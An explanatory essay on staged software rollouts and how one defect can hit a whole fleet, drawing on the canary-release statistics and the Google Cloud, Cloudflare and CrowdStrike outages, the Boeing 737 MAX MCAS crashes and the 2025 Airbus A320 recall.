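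The bake time is a waiting period between stages in which slow faults can appear. Microsoft considers 24 hours enough for most faults, provided they include the service's busiest period. At that rate, a change takes four days to pass through the first four rings. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises lengthening the wait at each stage to cover different time zones and habits.

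During the wait, engineers compare the canary with the rest of the fleet, which serves as a control group. They measure the two versions separately because overall figures can hide a fault. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the failure rate for the whole service is 1%, which could easily be ordinary noise. Google also warns against comparing the same machines before and after a change, because a difference between Sunday and Monday may have nothing to do with the software.

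Google suggests starting canary checks with clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and using no more than about a dozen measures. If the limits are too strict, operators get so many false alarms that they start to ignore them. Plausible wrong answers are harder to catch. A new version of a language model, for instance, can become less accurate without crashing. A bad canary can also damage the control group through a shared database. Both groups then get worse together and the comparison shows no difference, so Google also sets absolute limits.

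If the canary does much worse than the control group, the release system can stop the rollout and restore the old version without waiting for a person. Azure uses central policies to set how fast a change may spread, rather than leaving this to the change's developers. Rollback can be difficult when the new version has altered stored data, because the old version may be unable to read it.

Feature flags, which are settings that turn parts of a program on or off, allow finer control. A company can install new code everywhere with the flag off, then turn it on for one group of users at a time. If something goes wrong, the company can turn the flag off without reinstalling anything. But if it turns the flag on for everyone at once, a fault in the new code can still affect all users at the same time.

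### How many canaries are enough

Suppose a change breaks each machine with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n canaries survive is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so the company needs about 3/p canaries.

| Chance that the change breaks a machine | Canaries needed | Machines broken in a fleet of a million |
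|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1 | 950,000 or more |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 0 now, 100% after some later event | no number is enough | none at first, then all |

When a fault is active from the start, the more machines it would break, the easier it is to catch in a canary release. A change that crashes nearly every machine will almost certainly crash the first one that receives it. A fault that breaks one machine in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a canary of 1,000 machines, but it would break only about 100 machines in a fleet of a million.

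In practice a company needs more canaries than the formula suggests, because machines also crash for other reasons. If one machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, 30,000 canaries will have about 30 crashes, with a standard deviation of between five and six. A bad change that crashes one machine in 10,000 would add only three, too few to notice. With 400,000 canaries, the same change would add 40 crashes to the usual 400. That increase is twice the standard deviation of 20, so somebody might notice it.

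The canaries must also resemble the rest of the fleet. If a change breaks only machines with a certain graphics chip, and none of the canaries has one, then p is zero for the canaries, no matter how many there are. Azure's pilot stage includes a wider range of hardware to catch such faults.

The last row of the table describes a latent defect. No number of canaries in January 2012 would have revealed that Azure could not create certificates on 29 February. Other defects appear only under heavy traffic, so Google cautions against releasing only at quiet times. Some appear only when most of the fleet has the change, for example because all the updated machines send extra requests to one database. A defect may also stay hidden until someone writes a particular piece of data, as happened at Google.

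### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, a program that checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own database of policies, but Google copied policy changes to all regions almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a company that depends on Google Cloud, reprints Google's report on the failure:

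1. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the program region by region. The faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change happened during the rollout, so every stage went smoothly.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change introduced fields that were blank by mistake. It reached every region within seconds.
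3. Service Control tried to use a blank field and crashed, because the new code could not handle the error. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again, in region after region.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button" that could turn it off, which was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had taken effect everywhere within 40.

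Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the policy database. Service Control did not make each copy wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, which can prevent this kind of overload. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send some of the load to other databases, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

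In its first summary, Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Meet and eight other office products. Virtual machines that were already running kept running. The outage also stopped the system Google used to report outages, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some could not see the failure themselves because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

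Google said that a feature flag would have exposed the defect during testing, because it would have turned on the new check gradually, starting with Google's own projects. That is only partly convincing, because all regions would still have crashed if the first policy with blank fields had arrived after the check was on everywhere. The flag would have limited the damage if such a policy had arrived while the check was on in just a few places.

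Google's promise to spread policy data gradually, with time to check it, deals with the problem more directly. The company froze changes to Service Control and also promised to:

- put flags on all changes to critical programs, turned off by default;
- let requests through when a check breaks down, known as failing open;
- add random delays before retries;
- keep its monitoring and status pages running when Google Cloud is down.

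Failing open makes good sense for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds one does little harm. It would be riskier for permissions.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Bot Management, part of the software on Cloudflare's servers, uses a machine-learning model to classify each request to a customer's website as coming from a person or a program. The model uses about 60 traits, or "features", listed in a file. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine to keep up with attackers.

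According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the failure, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplied the feature list at 11:05 UTC. The program that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying which database to search. Under the new permissions, the search also returned a second set of the same columns, so the file contained duplicate entries.

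The traffic software had reserved memory for 200 features. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of the software hit an error it could not handle and stopped. (Cloudflare also said that the file had doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120.) From about 11:20, visitors to many websites saw an error page. The older version kept running but scored every request as coming from a bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

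Cloudflare was making the database change gradually. While only part of the database had the new permissions, each new file was good or bad depending on which part had produced it. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, and the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, also went down by coincidence. The staged change slowed the diagnosis without limiting the damage, because every bad file still went to the whole fleet.

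The engineers were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent out an old one at 14:30. Most traffic then flowed normally, though the last services did not recover until 17:06. During the outage, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

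A second outage came 17 days later, before the new safeguards were ready. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released their main change in stages and noticed that an internal testing tool did not support it. They turned the tool off with a second change, which reached the whole fleet within seconds and triggered a defect that had been in the older software for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic.

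Cloudflare already released new programs in stages, first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. The system could reverse a release automatically. In its plan of 19 December, Cloudflare (2025) prioritized preventing another outage like these two. It wanted to release changes to settings in the same way as programs.

Cloudflare (2026) reported that it had finished the plan by 1 May 2026. A new system called Snapstone packages a change to settings or data, releases it gradually and reverses it if error rates rise. A machine that cannot read a new file keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if it has no old one. Engineers may no longer use the programming shortcut that turned an oversized file into a crash. More than 200 staff also practised using emergency access routes, because security systems had kept some of them from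 the tools they needed during both outages.

Cloudflare says that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. But in February 2026, as part of the same safety programme, engineers tried to automate the removal of blocks of customers' internet addresses, which staff had been doing by hand. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged that this change caused another outage.

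### Emergency fixes and the stages they skip

Staging delays every change, including the fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. Microsoft therefore lets urgent fixes skip stages. Fixes for the most severe faults can go straight to the affected machines, fixes for the next most severe must pass through ring 0, and anything less urgent goes through every ring. Azure can also send a change to its entire fleet at once to close an extremely critical security flaw. Microsoft advises companies to decide in advance who may approve such shortcuts, and to run any skipped tests while the release is under way.

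AI tools have made this conflict much worse by finding flaws faster than organisations can test the fixes. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026).

More fixes would cause more failures even if nobody hurried. If each fix had a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 16% with 170 fixes and about 75% with 1,400. Hurrying also raises the risk of each fix. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing.

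Most flaws do not need that speed. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, counted 100,000 made public in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Quick patching may have kept that number down, and nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Still, a company that sent every fix by the emergency route would take the extra risk mostly for flaws that attackers never use.

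Even an urgent patch can usually be tested on a few machines for an hour before it goes to the rest. By the arithmetic above, an hour is long enough to catch a patch that crashes nearly every machine that receives it, as CrowdStrike's unstaged update did in July 2024. The test would not catch a rare fault, or one that appears only during the Monday morning rush.

### The outages of November 2026

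Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted email, flights and banking in the United States. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues amid accelerated AI bug discovery*, and Stanciuc describe several:

| Organisation | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up to 450 million users lost email for nearly a day | Two bugs in its network software |
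| Federal Aviation Administration | Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights | A router in El Dorado, Arkansas |
| United Airlines | Pilots' software failed for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights | An unspecified technical problem |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay failed | An unspecified technical problem |
| JPMorgan Chase | Customers had trouble reaching their money | Disputed |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information failed | Disputed |

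Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages too. *The Washington Sun*, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were to blame. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, then linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks.

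On 18 November the fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the *Sun*'s claim misleading. Its article *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) pointed out that official explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the claim. Six days later, a named source supported it. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that real-time security patching prompted by AI was behind the recent glitches at banks, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026).

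The evidence that patches caused the failures is therefore fairly good for Bank of America, whose chief executive, Moynihan, blamed them, and weaker for JPMorgan and the NSA. It does not extend to the grounded flights, which the aviation agency traced to a router. Even Moynihan's statement is much weaker evidence than the reports in which Google and Cloudflare traced each failure to particular code. A bank also has some reason to prefer this explanation, since fixing security flaws sounds better than running old systems. John Cosgrove, who advises companies on security, told Reuters, in the report that The Straits Times republished, that banks had built up technical problems by cutting costs and could not keep up with the pace of change.

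The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said there was no indication that the outages were related, but he also blamed them on patching at a much larger scale than before. Both statements can be true, because organisations that are all under pressure to change their systems quickly are more likely to have failures in the same week, even if no single update reached them all. As far as anyone has reported, none did.

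Experts disagree about whether companies could have avoided this. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called it "a failure of implementation", because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He hopes that the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. In October 2026, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by a single AI model, Anthropic's Mythos.

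## The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

A staged rollout protects a fleet only if someone recognises the first failure as a warning about the rest. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX, then a new airliner, crashed off Indonesia after a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. Every 737 MAX had the same program, but regulators let the others keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia for much the same reason. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, in most countries for at least 20 months.

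### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high, the engine housings produce extra lift that tends to raise it further. Safety rules require that pilots have to pull steadily harder on the controls as an aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The extra lift meant that the MAX could approach a stall without this increase in force. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s.

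MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, in these steps:

1. The pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down, at about 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds, or 2.5 degrees in all.
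3. The pilot could stop this and reverse it with a thumb switch on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose would reduce the angle-of-attack reading and MCAS would stop, but if the vane was faulty, the reading stayed high however far the nose dropped. Two uncorrected activations in a row could move the stabiliser close to its limit. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted a runaway stabiliser motor. Boeing disabled that interruption for MCAS because the system had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

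In the original design, MCAS moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only in sharp turns at high speed, and only if a second kind of sensor also detected strong acceleration. Test flights in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition, so one faulty vane could activate a much stronger system.

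Boeing considered a false activation in its safety analysis but assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and react within about four seconds. That assumption made a single sensor seem acceptable. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes contrary evidence that Boeing had from 2012. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result "catastrophic".

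Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and most pilots did not know it existed. The company was selling the MAX as an update that required little extra training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. The Republic reported that investigators found Boeing had not told key FAA officials about the changes to MCAS before those officials set the training requirements.

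### Lion Air flight 610

The chain of events in Indonesia began on 28 October 2018, when mechanics in Bali replaced the left vane on a two-month-old Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand one. A workshop in Florida had calibrated the replacement wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, could not establish that the mechanics had tested it properly (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019).

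On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the pilots had a stall warning most of the way, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they eventually cut off power to the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand with a wheel. They then continued to Jakarta instead of landing at the nearest suitable airport. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but he did not mention the stall warning or the stabiliser. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore worked on the wrong systems and cleared the aircraft to fly.

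The next morning another crew flew the aircraft as flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An Indonesian diver later died during the recovery work.

KNKT listed nine contributing factors, covering the design, the repair and the crew's flying. The crew never turned to the runaway-stabiliser checklist, and the first officer needed about four minutes to find a different one. Weaknesses that both pilots had shown in training reappeared on the flight. But the investigators also noted that the pilots faced several alarms and frequent radio calls at once, and that nothing in their manuals explained what was moving the stabiliser.

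A software mistake also made the faulty vane harder to find. The MAX was supposed to show a warning when its two vanes disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display. A warning on the evening flight would have given the mechanics in Jakarta a direct clue.

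### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. The FAA's directive of 7 November 2018 did not mention MCAS, FlightGlobal reported, but Boeing described the system in a message to airlines three days later.

On 10 March 2019, soon after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right vane showed about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down. Within a few minutes the pilots cut off the stabiliser motor, as the directive required. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was exceeding its maximum permitted speed. At that speed the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. The pilots apparently switched the motor back on to use the thumb switches, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off,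 killing all 157 people on board.

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. They named MCAS's repeated commands as the most probable cause and attributed the bad reading to an electrical fault. American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, accepted MCAS's role but thought a bird had probably knocked the vane off. They also thought the report said too little about the crew's failure to reduce power and control the speed. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience.

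Boeing's analysis was flawed even though the criticism of the crews is partly fair. Of the three crews known to have faced a false MCAS activation in service, two lost control. A safety analysis has to account for the pilots airlines actually employ, including tired and inexperienced ones.

### One defect, separate crashes

About 390 of the aircraft were in service by March 2019, and any of them could have crashed in the same way. They did not all crash at once because a crash required a bad reading from that aircraft's own sensor. The Lion Air aircraft's vane was badly calibrated, and the Ethiopian aircraft's vane failed in flight. These faults did not spread between aircraft, whereas AT&T's failure spread through messages from switch to switch.

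Unlike the crashes, the grounding affected every copy of the software at once. China grounded its aircraft the day after the Ethiopian crash, and Europe did so the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage had linked the two flights.

When local conditions trigger a flaw, people have time to act between the first failure and the second. The second 737 MAX crash came 132 days after the first. Regulators suspected MCAS within two weeks of the first crash, but lost the remaining time deciding how dangerous it was.

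### The forecast of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a risk analysis of the fleet using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Analysts using this method estimate how often a fault will occur over a fleet's life, then multiply that by the chance that the fault leads to a crash and by the number of people likely to die.

The Columbian reports that the analysis forecast 15.4 crashes of the 737 MAX and 2,921 deaths over 30 to 40 years if nobody corrected the flaw. That is about one crash every two or three years, with 190 deaths in each. The FAA must issue at least a directive when a forecast exceeds 0.02 crashes, and this one was 770 times that limit. The House committee made the analysis public a year later.

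According to the committee, the forecast assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that 99 crews in 100 would successfully follow the November directive. At a 1% failure rate, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations, or about one for every three aircraft. If one crew in ten failed instead, the same calculation would give 154 crashes.

The FAA had little evidence for the 1% failure rate. By December two crews had faced a false activation, and one had crashed. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better. But it was relying on a page of instructions to cut the failure rate from roughly one in two to one in a hundred.

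### Why the fleet kept flying

The forecast was for a fleet that flew its whole life without a correction, but Boeing was expected to supply one soon. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, said the analysis was done to decide how quickly to require the correction. The FAA's review board considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until it arrived. Boeing said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's.

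The calculated danger over a few months looked small. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. Between 3 December and 10 March, roughly 350 aircraft were in service for 97 days, or about 93 aircraft-years. By the FAA's own assumptions, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1%.

What happened on flight 302 suggests that the second crash reflected wrong assumptions rather than very bad luck. The pilots had the FAA's instructions and followed the main one, but they were flying too fast to turn the stiff trim wheel by hand. The 1% estimate didn't account for a crew that did most things right and still crashed.

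The decision would be open to criticism even if the figure had been correct. A 1% chance of a crash in three months is very high for a modern airliner, and the FAA could have grounded the aircraft until the correction was ready. The arguments against grounding were the certain expense and disruption for airlines and passengers, and the belief that trained pilots could cope.

### What the National Academies criticised

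Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM, the FAA's risk assessment method, and a committee of the National Academies of Sciences published the review in 2022. The Columbian reported that the FAA declined to discuss its analysis of the MAX with the committee, so the committee assessed TARAM in general and made 13 recommendations.

The committee's main objection was that precise-looking results rested on personal judgement. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, described an analysis of a different fault in which he asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly, received hugely varying answers, and settled on one in 100. Another choice could have changed the result considerably. The committee wanted analysts to show how much their results change with the inputs, and wanted the FAA to measure how crews actually perform in a wide range of conditions. It suggested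 the methods of nuclear regulators as a model.

The committee also asked for independent review of important analyses. The FAA had only one recognised expert on TARAM, because the others had retired, and no formal training course in it. A second expert might not have known the right failure rate for the MAX either, but would have had reason to ask where the 1% came from.

### The redesign and the return to service

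Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways. The program now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time that angle becomes too high. It can no longer move the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Any one of these changes would probably have prevented both crashes.

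The redesign took much longer than the few weeks Boeing had first suggested, because regulators went on to examine the rest of the flight-control system. Boeing also had to make the two flight-control computers check each other, restore the missing warning and move some wiring. Pilots now had to train in a simulator, the expense Boeing had tried to spare its customers. The FAA let the aircraft return to service on 18 November 2020, twenty months after grounding it. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

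### Boeing's costs and the criminal case

In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion. Compensation to airlines made up $8.3 billion of this, and the rest was the extra cost of slowing and suspending production. The estimate leaves out legal penalties and lost orders. The pandemic began soon afterwards, so nobody can cleanly separate Boeing's later losses on the MAX from the effects of the collapse in air travel.

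The Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the case after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of that money was compensation to airlines, which Boeing had already accounted for. The only individual charged was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

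*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, recounts what followed. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement worth $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, under which the department would not prosecute. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November.

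Some of the victims' families asked the appeals court to revive the case. It refused on 31 March 2026, holding that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, said that Boeing had escaped criminal accountability "for killing 346 people". Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the agreement. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing has no conviction over the crashes, though prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

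Civil claims have continued separately. In one, an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on flight 302 (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

Seven years after the Lion Air crash, a much milder incident led to a much faster response. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop lasted four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's accident investigators. The autopilot stayed on and corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the official account reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025).

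Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The ELAC on the JetBlue aircraft had the latest version of its software. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. The directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before an aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

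The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, some 60% of those in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most could be fixed by reinstalling the previous software, which many airlines did overnight. About 1,000 older aircraft also needed their old hardware back. All Nippon Airways and Jetstar each cancelled around 90 flights. The Colombian airline Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel over about the next ten days. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix by 1 December.

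| | Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the first accident or incident | 189 deaths | 22 minor injuries |
| Time until regulators stopped the fleet | 135 days | 29 days |
| Aircraft affected | about 390 | about 6,000 |
| Remedy | a redesign | the previous version |
| Time on the ground | 20 months or more | hours or days for most |

The cause is still uncertain. A fast particle may have changed a single bit in a computer's memory on the JetBlue flight. *Single event upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, notes that no burst of solar protons was under way in late October, so most specialists think a cosmic ray is more likely. BEA adds that the nose probably dropped while control was passing from one ELAC to another. In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134*, which still called the computer's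 malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

The two explanations imply different risks for a fleet. A stray cosmic ray is a local trigger that would upset one aircraft at a time. A strong solar storm is closer to a common trigger, because it would expose aircraft on many routes to extra particles within the same few hours. Regulators acted before they knew which it was. In EASA's worst case, the aircraft would move violently enough to exceed the strength of the airframe.

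Airbus and the regulators may have learned from the MAX, but they also had an easier decision. The 737 MAX needed MCAS to meet the rules on handling, so nobody could roll it back to a version without the system, and caution meant a grounding of unknown length. The A320 had a proven earlier version of its software that a mechanic could install during a night stop. However, FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the suspect software was itself a safety update, meant to protect against loss of control in flight, so airlines that removed it gave up whatever protection it had added.

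## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many of them could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not help computers that crashed every time they started. Somebody usually had to repair those by hand, whereas mechanics could reinstall the A320's earlier software because the aircraft's computers still worked. Fourteen years before the CrowdStrike outage, an antivirus update had disabled computers in much the same way as CrowdStrike's file.

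### The McAfee update of 2010

Antivirus companies send out small data files, daily or more often, that describe new malicious software. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released a file meant to detect a virus called Wecorl. On some computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's program wrongly identified `svchost.exe`, which Windows needs for many basic services, as the virus and blocked or removed it. Those computers restarted repeatedly, and many lost their network connection.

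Companies used a central program to send McAfee's files to all their computers. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, wrote that this program appeared to have spread the bad file faster, and that it could not undo the damage because the affected computers were off the network. A technician usually had to start each computer in safe mode (a stripped-down form of Windows for repairs), copy a correction onto it and replace `svchost.exe` if it was missing. The head of a computer forensics firm estimated 30 minutes of work per machine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

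InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reported that the same man said one multinational company had 50,000 computers to repair. A third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients except trauma cases, and Kentucky state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

McAfee said the update had affected less than half of one percent of its business accounts, but did not say how many computers had failed. Some outsiders guessed 300,000, which is half of one percent of the 60 million business users McAfee protected. But one account could include tens of thousands of computers, so the percentage of accounts is little help in estimating the number of computers. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reports that the fault apparently occurred only with a scanning setting that was off by default. This probably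 limited the number of failures.

McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing process and offered to pay reasonable repair costs. Some customers had protected themselves. One of Bruneau's readers wrote that his organisation always sent new files to a small group of computers before the rest. CrowdStrike's customers could not do this in 2024. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's co-founder and chief executive, was McAfee's chief technology officer during the 2010 failure.

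### Two routes into the kernel

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch programs start and can stop a malicious file from being saved. It loads early so that malware cannot start first. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but a serious error in the kernel causes Windows to halt the whole computer and show a blue screen.

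The sensor received updates by two routes, which CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes:

| | New sensor version | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Program code, including templates for detection rules | Rules that fill in the templates |
| Main checks before release | Automated and manual tests | An automatic validator |
| Who received it first | CrowdStrike's staff, then early adopters | Every suitable computer that was online |
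| Customers' choice | The latest version, or one or two versions behind | None |

CrowdStrike treated the rules as configuration data rather than code. It sent them out several times a day in "channel files", so that sensors could recognise new attack methods without a new software version. Microsoft's certification programme for kernel software tested each sensor version with the channel files that existed at the time, so it did not cover later rules.

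Customers who cautiously stayed two sensor versions behind still received new rules immediately. The faulty file affected sensor versions 7.11 and later. CrowdStrike had released 7.11 almost five months earlier, so many of these customers were probably running an affected version.

The need for speed justifies a separate route, but not skipping a trial on a few computers, especially with this file. CrowdStrike had released four rules for the template between 5 March and 24 April and then none for 12 weeks, so an hour's delay would have done little harm.

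### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a template's definition and the sensor's code. Version 7.11 of the sensor introduced the template to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 fields for a rule to examine, but the code supplied only 20 values.

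For each field, a rule contains either a pattern to look for or a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor's check worked roughly like this:

```
for each field from 1 to 21:
    if the rule has a wildcard here:
        go on to the next field        # no need to look at the value
    fetch the value for this field     # there is no value 21
    compare it with the rule's pattern
```

All the earlier rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to fetch the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a pattern in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 memory addresses.

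Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. The memory just after the list held unrelated data, which the sensor treated as an address. The code checked that this value was not empty, but it could not detect that the value was not an address. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the value did not point to valid memory, and Windows halted.

Several safeguards could have caught the mismatch:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
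|---|---|
| Tools that build the sensor | They did not compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| 12 automated test cases | Their rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | It used a rule that matched any value |
| Four rules in live use | They all had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Validator | It checked new rules against the definition, which listed 21 fields |
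| The sensor | It did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

The tests and the live rules avoided the same field, so months of normal operation on millions of computers revealed no more about it than the first test had. The live rules' success had seemed to be independent evidence that the template was safe, and CrowdStrike cited it as one of its reasons for releasing the July rules.

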